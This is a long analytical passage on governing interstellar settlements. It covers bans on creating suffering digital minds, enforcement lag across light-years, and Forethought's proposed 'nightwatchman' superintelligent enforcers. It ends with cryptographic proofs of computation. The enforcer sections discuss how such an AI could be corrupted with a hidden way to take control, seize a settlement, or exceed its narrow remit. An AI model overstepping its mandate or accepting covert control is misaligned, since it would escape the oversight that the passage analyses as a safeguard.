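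A law passed soon after the first offence may still have been passed in good faith, because legislatures rarely ban things that nobody has tried to do. A better test than timing is whether the rule would still restrict anyone if the burdened group did not exist. Without Santería, Hialeah's ordinances would have restricted almost no one. Bigamy is a mixed case. England made it a serious crime in 1604, more than two centuries before Mormonism existed, but Congress passed its 1862 law with Utah in mind.

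A low residual value doesn't prove bad faith. Measuring it also requires someone to judge how central a practice is to a way of life, which Scalia didn't want courts to do. An assembly should at least ask the community for its own estimate, though the community has a reason to exaggerate.

### A ban with exemptions and a ban without

Suppose the assembly forbids creating suffering minds but exempts "customary agriculture" and "public nature reserves". Most of its members raise animals in crowded sheds and plan to stock new planets with deer and wolves. The rule bars the sect from simulating even one sinner. It also bars wilderness lovers from seeding planets in their own way, because their planets would not be public reserves.

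This ban fails the questions about other reasons and about comparable harms. Its purpose is to prevent suffering, and on the reasoning in *Tandon*, acts that do similar damage to that purpose are comparable whatever the motive. It would therefore not help those who wrote the ban to answer that they don't want their pigs to suffer, whereas the sect wants its sinners to. The exemptions could also defeat the ban. If the sect would cause 1,000 units of expected harm and 99 other communities each run farms that cause 40, the farms account for 3,960 of the 4,960 units, so about 80 per cent of the harm would continue even if enforcers stopped the sect completely.

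The rule would be easier to defend if the harms really did differ if, for example, the sect's sinners would suffer far more intensely than any pig. The assembly could then forbid only suffering above a certain level, but it would have to set that level from evidence about pain and apply it to the farms too. If it first measured the pigs' suffering and then set the limit just above it, the sect would have good reason to call the rule a disguised ban on its own practice.

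Now suppose the assembly exempts nothing. Farmers must either raise animals that don't suffer severely or stop farming animals, and nobody may stock a new planet with wildlife that will starve. People may still leave existing forests alone. The ban would still be useful if the sect disappeared, because companies might create suffering workers out of indifference.

Even this assembly would need to exempt ordinary parenthood, because the majority has children, but the sect can use that exemption too. An exemption open to everyone on the same terms, such as one that requires parents to care for their children and treat their pain, is weak evidence that the rule's neutrality is a disguise. An exemption for "customary agriculture" is stronger evidence, because the word "customary" favours whoever wrote the list.

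The ban would still affect communities very unequally. If animal farming makes up 5 per cent of what most communities value, and meat grown without animals recovers four-fifths of that, their residual value is 0.99, while the sect's is about 0.1. The ban passes the tests of reach, exemptions and purpose, and is not a disguised exclusion, but it still excludes the sect in effect.

### When exclusion is justified

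Supporters of the ban can reply that this exclusion is fair because the forbidden act has victims. A man who wears a skullcap hurts nobody, and the person most at risk from peyote is usually the worshipper. But a simulated sinner is in the same position as the victim of human sacrifice in Waite's example. Fairness between communities can't require torturing someone else so that one community loses less.

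The choice between *Smith* and strict scrutiny makes little difference here. Even judges who want to overrule *Smith* would let a government forbid human sacrifice, since protecting life is a compelling reason. The choice would matter more in milder or more doubtful cases. A sweeping licensing system for software would need only a reasonable purpose under *Smith*, but under strict scrutiny the assembly would have to show that no narrower rule would protect the victims. That requirement would help historians and people who want to explore new kinds of mind.

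The reply also assumes that there are victims. Defenders of kosher slaughter say that a proper cut makes the animal unconscious within seconds, so they deny the cruelty instead of claiming a right to commit it. A community that thinks digital computers can't be conscious would likewise deny that its software suffers. By enforcing the rule against that community, the assembly would impose a disputed theory of mind as well as a moral rule. This could still be right as a precaution, but the assembly should then say how likely it thinks the suffering is, and apply the same standard of evidence to its own treatment of fish and insects.

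An honest assembly would tell the sect before it signed anything that the rule removes about nine-tenths of what the sect wants, and would not list the sect among the communities whose ways of life the scheme protects. The assembly would publish every exemption with the reason for it, and let the burdened communities respond in public. It would also ban only the act of tormenting, so that a member of the sect who believed in hell but never tormented anyone would lose nothing for that belief.

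The "notwithstanding clause" in Canada's constitution lets a legislature override certain rights, including religious freedom, but the law must declare the override, which lapses after five years unless lawmakers renew it. Quebec used the clause for its ban on religious symbols, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that use in November 2026. The premier of Quebec called the ruling a victory for secularism, while the premier of Manitoba called the law "legislated discrimination". The clause did not resolve their disagreement about whom the law excludes, but it did require Quebec's lawmakers to acknowledge the override openly and vote on it again.

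## What distance does to detection and punishment

A community that promises never to create suffering minds could break its promise after settling light-years away from anyone who objects. Outsiders would have to learn of the violation and then travel to the site. The response lag is the time from the violation until an outside party can act on it.

### A crime 4.2 light-years away

Suppose the sect that wants to punish simulated sinners settles at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, about 4.2 light-years away. When it starts the punishments, the only sign at first is that a bank of computers there draws more power and gets warmer. Perhaps a horrified member sends a radio message to Earth, which takes 4.2 years to arrive. If Earth sends a force at half the speed of light on the day it receives the message, the force arrives 8.4 years later, or 12.6 years after the punishments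 began. Earth then waits another 4.2 years to learn whether the force succeeded.

For a distance d, the speed of light c and a travel speed v, the shortest possible lag is

lag = d/c + d/v

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so at half light speed the lag is 7.5 million years. Faster ships shorten the lag, but it can't fall below 2d/c, which is 8.4 years for Proxima and 5 million for Andromeda. They also need far more energy, since a ship at 99 per cent of light speed has about 39 times the kinetic energy of the same ship at half light speed. The formula leaves out the time people need to notice the crime, argue about it and build a fleet.

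An informal estimate, based on the sunlight needed to grow one person's food, is that a star like the Sun could support 10^20 human-scale lives. If so, 1 per cent of its output could run 10^18 minds, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Over 12.6 years, those minds would endure about 1.3 × 10^19 years of torment. If each of the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived had reached 70, their lives would add up to 7 × 10^12 years, a total the sect would reach in under four minutes. Even if the estimate is a million times too high, the sect would reach that total in seven years, before any force could arrive.

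This harm could still be a small fraction of what the sect intended. If the sect meant to run its hell in Andromeda for a billion years, a force that reliably ended it after 7.5 million would prevent more than 99 per cent of the suffering. The escape rate would be under 0.01, far below the 0.35 at which the rule stopped being better than exclusion in the earlier model. The sect could raise the escape rate by using up its energy early, since it would know roughly when a force might come. One problem worse than slowness is that nobody outside may ever notice the crime.

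### What outsiders can see

Computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. If a community surrounds a star with solar collectors, distant astronomers will see an infrared glow replace the starlight as it dims. Spreading out doesn't help a community hide. According to *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of an essay on space war, billions of scattered habitats give off the same total heat as one concentrated settlement. Engines are also easy to detect. *Colder Wars*, an essay on deterrence in space, claims that telescopes could already spot something like the Space Shuttle manoeuvring as far away as the asteroid belt.

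A distant observer can tell from a community's heat how much energy it uses, but not what it uses the energy for. Forethought notes that from space, computers running "hedonium", its word for matter devoted to producing bliss, would probably look much like computers running uploaded people. Computers running tormented sinners would presumably look the same. The observer could therefore enforce a limit on total computing but not a ban on suffering, and the limit would badly hurt harmless digital communities.

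A ban on seeding planets with life is easier to check from far away, because astronomers can look for oxygen in a planet's air. Finding oxygen would suggest that somebody had broken the ban, but it wouldn't show whether anything on the planet could suffer, since on Earth oxygen began to build up more than a billion years before animals appeared.

*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would apply to other stars. Under the treaty, governments keep jurisdiction over the people and objects they launch, must supervise private groups, and may inspect one another's installations after giving reasonable notice. No government has yet tested this right of inspection, and Haqq-Misra thinks sending someone to inspect interstellar equipment may be infeasible.

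A surprise visit would be impossible. Light from an inspector's departure would reach Proxima after 4.2 years, and an inspector travelling at half the speed of light would arrive 4.2 years after that. The sect would have time to delete the sinners on its computers and replace them with choirs before the inspector arrived.

That leaves Earth with reports from inside, but the sect could block honest messages and send cheerful ones, and its enemies could forge a cry for help. Earth could ask follow-up questions, but each answer would arrive 8.4 years after the question was sent.

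### Retaliation between galaxies

Outsiders who can't send a force could still stop cooperating with a cheat. On Earth, people often keep bargains because they expect tit-for-tat, in which each side does what the other did last time. Forethought's nightwatchman essay explains with an example why this is difficult across galaxies. Earl, on Earth, agrees to run hedonium if Andy, in Andromeda, runs copies of Earl. Andy cheats from the start, but Earl runs hedonium for about two million years before he finds out. Warning Andy's other trading partners may take even longer.

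Whether Andy gains by cheating depends on how much he values the distant future. Suppose that Earl's help is worth b to him each year and his own side of the bargain costs him k. Suppose also that there is a small chance, δ, each year that the trade will end for some unrelated reason. If news of cheating takes T years to arrive, honesty pays only when

k/b < exp(−δT)

With δ at one in a million and T at 2.5 million years, the right-hand side is about 0.08, so Andy will cheat unless what he gives up is worth less than 8 per cent of what he gets. For partners 4.2 light-years apart, the figure is above 99.99 per cent, so they can sustain almost any worthwhile bargain. For Earl and Andy, it is also above 99 per cent if δ is one in a billion. Tit-for-tat between galaxies is therefore possible in principle, but only if the partners can expect to keep trading for hundreds of millions of years or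 more and Earl can tell when Andy is cheating.

Tit-for-tat is an even weaker threat against the sect. Other communities could hardly retaliate with torment of their own, and a sect with its own galaxy may not need to trade with them.

Somebody would also have to supply a force. Forethought expects galaxies near an aggressor not to intervene and to strengthen their own defences, and they might respond in the same way to torment that doesn't threaten them. Even inhabitants who care about the torment would rather let others supply the force, just as they would rather let others pay communities to abstain, and collecting taxes from distant galaxies would require the same long-range enforcement. Distance also makes waiting more tempting, because another galaxy may already have sent a fleet and the news may take millions of years to arrive.

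A permanent enforcement body could settle in advance who pays for enforcement, but Haqq-Misra doubts that major spacefaring states would accept a body with authority over them. The United States, for example, has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and he attributes such refusals partly to the authority the convention created over seabed mining. He offers his doubt about spacefaring states as a working hypothesis, since future politics may be very different.

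### When defenders have the advantage

A force that reaches the sect must still defeat it. If holding a star system is much easier than attacking it, a condition called defence dominance, violators are as safe as everyone else. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that the first owners of star systems might then be able to hold them indefinitely. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody found a better way to attack, but a civilisation that had already discovered every useful technology would have no new methods of attack left to find.

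The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a detailed case for defence dominance in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between two equally strong galaxies, each using the energy of all its stars. Rob Wiblin, who presents the argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains how the attacker's weapons would perform:

- Lasers arrive without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. It can hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.
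- Missiles travelling near light speed can steer towards their targets. At 90 per cent of light speed, though, they give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and a small push is enough to make them miss.
- Invasion ships have to slow down, and their exhaust would give them away for thousands of years.

Invasion ships must also carry their braking fuel the whole way, as Millidge points out in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes. If a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed, about the best that fusion engines might manage, stopping from half light speed takes more than 200 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrives.

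Punishing the sect properly would take an invasion. Lasers or missiles might destroy its computers, but they would also kill the sinners inside. Some people would consider that a mercy, but it would conflict with the rule's purpose, which is to protect those minds.

The anonymous critique disputes several steps in Millidge's argument. Light spreads as it travels, so an infrared beam from a mirror a thousand kilometres wide would be tens of millions of kilometres across by the time it reached another galaxy. Ships could brake without fuel by using magnetic sails that push against the thin gas in space. The critique also objects that Millidge assumes much of his conclusion by making the two sides equal. It still accepts that defenders probably have the advantage, but ten thousand galaxies acting together would outmatch one sect if they could agree to share the burden.

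Millidge's case for defence dominance is about galaxies. It is weaker for single star systems because, as Wiblin notes, the defender's advantage grows with distance. Between neighbouring stars, that advantage may be much smaller. Defenders would have less than six months' warning of a missile launched from 4.2 light-years away at 90 per cent of light speed.

*Colder Wars* argues that attackers have the advantage. They could push comets or asteroids towards a planet from the outskirts of its own star system, and the survivors might never learn who had done it. The essay concedes that planets can have bigger lasers and thicker armour than any ship, and leaves open which side this favours. Even if attackers would win, such an attack makes a poor punishment, because it won't teach other communities to keep the rule if nobody can tell who carried it out or why.

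Strategists disagree about whether attackers have the advantage even in conflicts over today's satellites, so confidence about wars between galaxies seems premature. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the belief that they do a misperception, while Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that new technology does favour attackers.

Millidge allows for two relevant exceptions. The first is a young civilisation, which may be easy to destroy before it has prepared its defences. Outsiders could therefore attack the sect soon after it settles, but the sect might not have done anything wrong yet, and attacking it for what it wants to do would be a violent form of value screening.

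The other exception is an attacker with ideological reasons to fight, such as a wish to rescue suffering minds, who may go to war even if they would lose more than they could gain by conquest. Wiblin suggests that such attackers might get what they want with fewer losses by negotiating, but a sect that nobody can defeat could demand a great deal in return.

If defenders always win, the escape rate for distant rule-breakers is close to 1. With the earlier model's figures, conditional inclusion would then be worth −130, compared with −100 for free admission, because the assembly would spend resources on enforcement that prevented nothing.

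### Beyond the last signal

The expansion of the universe will eventually put many settlements out of reach. Because the expansion is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today can only reach galaxies within a certain distance, called the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. Astronomers can see light that left those galaxies long ago, but light leaving them now will never reach Earth.

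The horizon is roughly 16 billion light-years away, measuring all distances as they are today. Settlers who left now at half light speed could eventually reach galaxies up to about 8 billion light-years away. For Earth to punish a crime they committed on arrival, the settlers would have to travel out, light from the crime would have to reach Earth, and a force would have to travel out at the same speed as the settlers. If the galaxy is at distance d, these three journeys use up 2d + d + 2d of the 16 billion, so d can be at most 3.2 billion light-years. Only about 6 per cent of the galaxies the settlers could reach are that close.

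Closer neighbours could detect and punish some of the remaining violations, but not forever. Gravity holds Andromeda and the Milky Way together, so they should stay in contact. Galaxies outside their group will drift out of reach over roughly 150 billion years, and the smallest stars will keep shining for trillions of years after that. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come in this later period. A patient sect in a distant galaxy could obey the rule until nobody outside could ever find out, and then create its hell.

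Tit-for-tat also weakens if two distant partners know when their contact will end. Cheating near the end could never bring retaliation, so each would expect the other to cheat then. Each would therefore have less reason to be honest shortly before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange.

### Three months from the capital

In a note to its nightwatchman essay, Forethought credits Kevin Kohler with the observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. If a message and an army each took three months, the response lag was six months. At half light speed, the lag is about 25 times as long for Proxima and 15 million times as long for Andromeda.

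Three months was never a strict limit. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, even though for much of that time a letter from Madrid could take a year or more to arrive. But long delays left a lot of power in local hands. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* gives the example of chartered companies such as the British East India Company, which ran "quasi-sovereign systems across oceans".

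Empires could also punish officials years after an offence, because many of them eventually came home. The British Parliament impeached Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the East India Company, and the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795, ten years after he had left India. Officials like Hastings often had family and property in Britain and hoped to retire there, so they had reason to fear even a slow trial. People who settle another galaxy will probably never return.

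*Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* argues that no government in the solar system could keep long-term control of settlements beyond the closest handful of stars, at most. Its author, who has no scientific background and wrote it after a couple of days' thought, advises readers to treat the argument with caution. The essay suggests that governments might instead send machines to harvest distant stars and bring the resources home, as long as the machines couldn't start settlements.

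An assembly could deliver each community's share in this way and keep everyone close enough to watch. But transport would waste some of the resources, and whoever controlled the deliveries would have enormous power over every community. The alternative is to let communities leave and send an enforcer with each one, so that it is in place before anyone switches on a computer.

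## Enforcers that travel with the settlers

A resident enforcer is an enforcement system that people place inside a settlement at its founding, so that nobody has to cross light-years to stop a crime there. Forethought published its plan for one, the nightwatchman, on 26 August 2026. The name comes from the "nightwatchman state", the minimal government that Nozick defended. The nightwatchman would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than any human. It would have enough power to overrule everyone in the settlement, but could use it only to enforce a short code that includes a ban on astronomical suffering.

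### From launch to the second star

Suppose the sect that wants to punish simulated sinners applies to settle Proxima Centauri. Its probe may leave only with an enforcer on board. When the probe arrives, the enforcer is the strongest thing in the star system because almost nothing else is there. It then has to stay the strongest while the sect builds cities and factories, so it might monitor how fast industry grows and check all new superintelligent AIs. It would allow only those that shared its aims or could not interfere with it.

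The enforcer, or a delegate it trusts, also audits how the sect uses its computers and other resources, and stops any forbidden project. If the sect wants to settle a second star, the enforcer blocks the launch unless the probe carries a copy of the enforcer, so the scheme spreads as fast as the settlers do. The enforcer could also stop launches that waste resources, since settlers racing to claim territory might burn much of a star's energy.

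Forethought suggests two further duties for enforcers. Earl and Andy, the trading partners in different galaxies, could ask the enforcers at both ends to check that each kept his side of the bargain. Enforcers might also collect taxes to fund goods that everyone shares. These duties would solve real problems, but they would also extend the enforcers' role beyond preventing disasters.

Others had proposed similar systems. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, suggested that a superintelligence might watch a galaxy for dangerous projects, probably as many separate systems because messages between stars are slow. In a forum comment replying to this, which Forethought credits, Avi Parrack imagined guardians with great force but very few permissions, while ordinary people would have wide freedom and no such force. The space supplement to *AI 2040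 Plan A* then mentioned a nightwatchman on every probe, whose only job would be to stop colonies from seizing others' resources.

### Why the enforcer has to arrive first

Some crimes can't be punished because they kill everyone they affect. Starting vacuum decay may be one of them. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent experiment might create a bubble of altered physics that grows at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Forethought cites an estimate by Damon Binder, who puts the chance that a civilisation with the best possible technology could do this on purpose at about 25 per cent.

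Torment does leave people who could punish it, but the threat of punishment may not deter a sect that regards torment as a duty. Even a quick response could come too late. Suppose the sect hides its computers four light-hours from the enforcer, about as far as Neptune is from the Sun, and starts 10^18 suffering minds at once. By the time the first sign reaches the enforcer, those minds will together have suffered for about 65 times as many years as all humans in history would have lived if each had reached 70.

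The enforcer therefore has to check large programs before they run, or control who builds computers big enough to run them. Any ban then works much like a licensing requirement. Even if the code of conduct forbids only the outcome, a historian with a harmless war simulation may have to wait for the enforcer's approval.

An enforcer that sets out after the settlers may never gain control. If it leaves ten years after the sect and travels at the same speed, the sect's factories will have had ten years to grow before it arrives. If they double in size every year, they will be about a thousand times larger by then, while the enforcer will have only what one probe can carry. Any advantage that defenders have over attackers would then help the sect, though it would have helped an enforcer that was already there.

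The sect might also keep moving. If it travels at half light speed and an enforcer sets out a century later at 60 per cent of light speed, the chase takes 500 years and ends 300 light-years from Earth. Forethought would make exceptions only for probes that pose no threat, such as very slow ones or ones that can't copy themselves, and says nobody yet knows which probes would qualify.

### Ten billion chances to fail

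Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across every civilisation and the whole future, to be far below one. Suppose people settle 10^10 star systems, at most a tenth of the stars in the Milky Way, with one enforcer in each. If each enforcer has a chance q of ever failing, the expected number of failures is 10^10 × q, which is below 1 only if q is below 10^-10. Over a billion years, each enforcer's chance of failure would have to average less than 10^-19 a year.

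If each enforcer had a one-in-a-million chance of ever failing, which would be excellent for most machines, about ten thousand would fail. If people settled a billion galaxies in the same way, the limits would fall to 10^-19 for each enforcer and 10^-28 a year.

Whether the enforcers fail independently affects the chance of having any failures, but not the expected number. If they fail independently, one expected failure means a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a q of about 10^-12. If they can only fail all together, one expected failure means a one-in-ten-billion chance that all ten billion fail.

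The annual figure also assumes a constant risk, although hardware ages and opponents learn. The whole calculation assumes that failures don't spread, but a settlement that defeated its enforcer could launch unguarded probes towards empty stars and broadcast its method to sympathisers elsewhere.

No machine today comes close to these figures. Aviation regulators want an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours of flight. An enforcer would have to be nearly a hundred trillion times as reliable, and testing couldn't show that it was. To be 95 per cent confident of a failure rate below 10^-19 a year, engineers would need about 3 × 10^19 years of operation without a failure, which would take a million test enforcers thirty trillion years.

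Forethought hopes instead for backups, error correction and formally verified software, meaning programs mathematically proved to match a specification. Backups can make the calculated chance of failure very small. Suppose five units can each do the whole job, each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and repairs happen at the end of the year. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 10^-20, which is within the limit. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something disables every unit at once, adding more units will not reduce that chance.

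One reader of the essay proposed expanding more gradually. People would increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat, rather than hand out the reachable universe at once. It would take about seven steps for each person to have a full share of the Sun's output. While help was still only hours away, this could reveal kinds of failure that nobody had predicted. But it couldn't establish a rate of 10^-19, and settlers around one star might behave very differently from their descendants in another galaxy.

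A ban on suffering could still be worth having with much less reliable enforcers. If one enforcer in a thousand failed and all communities were equally dangerous, the escape rate would be about 0.001, far below the earlier model's break-even point of 0.35. But ten million star systems would have no working enforcer. That result would satisfy people who care about the proportion of harm prevented, but not people who find even one galactic hell intolerable. A ban on acts that could destroy the universe is different, because a single failure is enough to lose everything.

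### One design or many

Forethought sees a trade-off between identical enforcers, which would share any bug, and varied ones, which are more likely to include a flawed design.

Suppose each design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw, independently of the others. An assembly could send one design to all ten billion systems, or send each of ten thousand designs to a different million systems.

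| | One design | Ten thousand designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every enforcer works | 99.9% | About 0.005% |
| Chance that every enforcer fails | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| Expected share of systems without a working enforcer | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If one unguarded system can destroy the universe, the single design is far better, because it will probably leave no system unguarded. If the damage stays within each system, as it mostly would with suffering, the expected damage is the same either way. Many people would then prefer the varied designs, which almost rule out the loss of every system at once. Forethought's code covers both kinds of danger, so neither choice is best for the whole code.

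An assembly could get some of both advantages by sending three designs to every system and letting any two overrule the third. If each design has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, at least two of the three would be flawed only about three times in a million. Requiring two votes also makes it harder for one corrupted enforcer to seize the settlement.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal for keeping peace between countries on Earth, suggests instead that one system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision was within the agreed limits, and a third could carry it out. Or the United States and China could each build a nightwatchman to oversee the other, though somebody would still have to settle disputes between the two.

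All these arrangements work best if the designs have different flaws, but separate teams often make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one missile-defence program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

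Enforcers could share at least one flaw even if engineers built them very differently. If everyone relied on the same theory of consciousness, and it wrongly implied that computers can't suffer, all three designs would vote not to intervene when a bank of computers was in agony.

### Keeping the enforcer to its job

An enforcer able to find a hidden computing centre could also find a hidden printing press. Forethought accepts that nobody should trust any government with this power today, since tools for catching terrorists can also catch political dissidents. It replies that people will probably learn to build AI systems with exact limits that others can verify. Without strong guarantees of such limits, Forethought would probably oppose the plan.

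Such a guarantee is easier to imagine for a fairly precise rule, such as "No probe leaves without a copy of the enforcer", than for "No astronomical suffering". A proof that software follows its specification does not help much when people interpret a word in the specification differently, so someone has to decide the unclear cases. For the version on Earth, *A night-watchman ASI* suggests a panel that works like a court, or an instruction to simulate what an agreed panel would decide. Whoever chose the panel's members would have a great deal of influence over every settlement.

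Property is not much clearer. One commenter on that proposal asked whether squatting on private land counts as violence, and whether the nightwatchman should act if a government begins killing an ethnic minority that then tries to secede. In space, a tyrant might legally own a star system and demand that the enforcer protect him from the people living there. If the enforcer agreed, no revolution could succeed, but if it refused, it would have to judge who was entitled to rule, which goes well beyond a narrow code.

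A ban on all suffering minds would make the guarantee even harder to keep, because the enforcer might have to inspect almost every computer. That raises separate questions about what it may see and whom it may tell. Forethought's support depends on the enforcer having a narrow remit, so it does not automatically extend to the broader rule that conditional inclusion would need.

The builders could also corrupt the enforcer before launch. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the major powers agree on a written list of duties, and that each then verify that the training followed the list and that nobody inserted a secret way to take control. It calls this difficult but not absurd to hope for, and says the powers might proceed with only partial trust. It also accepts that China might join only if the night-watchman would not stop an invasion of Taiwan. A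 powerful community could similarly demand an exemption for its animal farms, and the enforcer would then protect that unfair exemption in every star system.

Critics of that proposal doubted that anyone could keep such a system limited. One described a worldwide monopoly on force as "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and preferred to develop better defensive technology. The same critic was more open to nightwatchmen with separate territories, if people could move between them. That could protect dissidents, but it would not help simulated sinners, who can't move. The sect would also choose the territory with the laxest nightwatchman. Another critic could not see how a machine could run the world and still leave people alone.

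A weaker system could watch for violations and raise an alarm without any power to stop them. It would be much less dangerous if captured. But local people would have to respond, and in a settlement founded to punish sinners, they might all support the crime. If the alarm had to go to another star, the response lag would return.

For people who dislike any surveillance, Forethought also suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted permanently out of contact, because a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. Everyone born later would live unwatched. Forethought concedes that this would not prevent suffering. A sect that wanted to inflict it could wait until the enforcers were off, so an enforcer that protects minds from suffering has to run forever, and keeping it reliable for that long is a separate difficulty.

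### What the community still owns

A community with a resident enforcer would not have final power in its own territory, but that alone wouldn't mean it owned nothing. A woman who owns a house in London lives under a state whose police can break down her door, and few people would say the house therefore isn't hers. Owning a kitchen knife doesn't include a right to stab people with it, and the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, in a 1961 essay, listed a ban on harmful use among the ordinary features of ownership.

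But the homeowner has some control over the police. She can vote, sue, complain to a newspaper or move abroad, and if the state becomes monstrous she can join a rebellion. A settlement couldn't rebel, because the enforcer's first task is to remain stronger than everyone else. It also couldn't escape by moving to another star, because a copy of the enforcer would go with it.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he wished. An enforcer that could interfere at will but left people alone would be like the kind master. An enforcer that could not exceed its code would be much less like him, provided that the people under the code had some control over its contents. The power to change the code therefore matters as much as the enforcer's good behaviour. If distant strangers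 could add prohibitions by a vote that the community was bound to lose, they would be its masters even if they never used that power.

The East India Company's treatment of Awadh, in northern India, provides a warning. Under a treaty of 1801, Awadh's ruler gave the Company about half of his territory. He kept his throne and court, but accepted the Company's troops and promised to follow its officers' advice. A British official known as the Resident lived in his capital. In 1856 the Company annexed the rest of Awadh, saying that his successors had governed badly. The Company was Awadh's guardian and also judged whether its rulers had kept the terms, and it gained territory by finding that they hadn't.

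An assembly could at least remove that motive by barring the enforcer, its builders and the neighbouring communities from receiving any share that a violator lost. The enforcer would still need its own energy and factories to stay ahead of the settlers, but the assembly could set in advance how much the enforcer could take.

Even under a perfectly honest enforcer, some communities would lose heavily while others would lose little. If a quarter of what a group values is living under nobody's authority, and running its own daily affairs recovers four-fifths of that quarter, its residual value is 0.95. But anarchists who think life under an unbeatable power is worthless have a residual value near 0, even though they never wanted to hurt anyone. Their loss comes from how the assembly enforces the ban, whereas the sect's comes from the ban itself. The anarchists have the better complaint, since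 the assembly could answer it by finding a less intrusive way to enforce the same rule.

Other communities might give up some control in return for a larger share. Neighbours have good reason to resist granting anyone a galaxy that no outsider may ever inspect, but they would have much less reason if a trustworthy auditor were already inside. Forethought would let a trusted delegate do the auditing, so a community might help to design the auditor that watches it. The community could keep more of its privacy if its computers could prove to the enforcer that they had followed the rule.

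## Cryptographic proof that a computation kept the rule

An enforcer that searched every computer in a settlement would learn nearly everything about the people living there. Verifiable computation could let the enforcer learn much less. The settlement would run a program and produce a proof, a file showing that its computers ran that program correctly. The enforcer would check the file instead of watching the computers or repeating their work.

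The community is the prover and the enforcer is the verifier. Before starting, the prover commits to the program and its input by publishing a short fingerprint of each. A hash function makes each fingerprint by scrambling data of any length into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data that produce the same string, so the prover can't swap in another program later. The prover runs the program, then sends the verifier the result and the proof.

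A proof system is sound if a prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted. It is succinct if the proof stays short and quick to check even when the computation was long. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, reports proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes for each component of a language model, whatever the component's size.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Imagine a colour-blind man with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would have less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which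 ball is red.

In the same way, a community could prove that it had run only programs listed in a licensing office's register, without revealing which ones it ran or what its people were thinking.

### Catching a false total

Verifiers catch lies about long computations by asking questions that the prover can't predict. Much of a neural network's work is multiplying grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method for proving that such sums are correct.

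Suppose a prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 17, but claims that the total is 20. Place the numbers at the corners of a square, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The formula

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

gives 3 at (0, 0), 5 at (0, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and 7 at (1, 1). It also has a value at every other point, and the verifier uses those values to catch the lie.

1. The verifier asks for a formula for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The true answer is 8 + x, which is 8 when x is 0 and 9 when x is 1, making 17. The prover needs 20, so it sends a false line such as 8 + 4x, which gives 8 and 12.
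2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The false line gives 48 there, but the true value is 18. The prover now has to defend 48.
3. The verifier asks for a formula for f(10, y). The true answer is −7 + 32y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18. The prover needs 48, so it sends 8 + 32y.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4. The prover's line gives 136, but f(10, 4) is 121, so the verifier rejects the claim.

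Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a crossing point. If the verifier chooses from a million values each time, the chance of that is at most two in a million.

The method saves nothing on a list of four numbers, but doubling the list adds only one round, so a billion numbers take 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs the value of f at one random point. The prover supplies it, with evidence that it matches the original commitment.

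Thirty rounds of questions between Earth and Proxima Centauri would take about 250 years. Provers avoid the wait with the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which they calculate each "random" number by hashing their own earlier messages, so the whole proof fits in one transmission. But a cheating prover can privately change its messages and try again until it gets convenient numbers, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success.

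### What proofs cost now

The prover uses most of the computing resources, because a proof has to account for every number the computation produced along the way. Xia and colleagues report that proving one small update to a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) used about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fit on one processor only because the program handled the model one layer at a time.

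Proof times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token (a word or part of one) from a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 23 milliseconds per token. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different hardware and proved different things.

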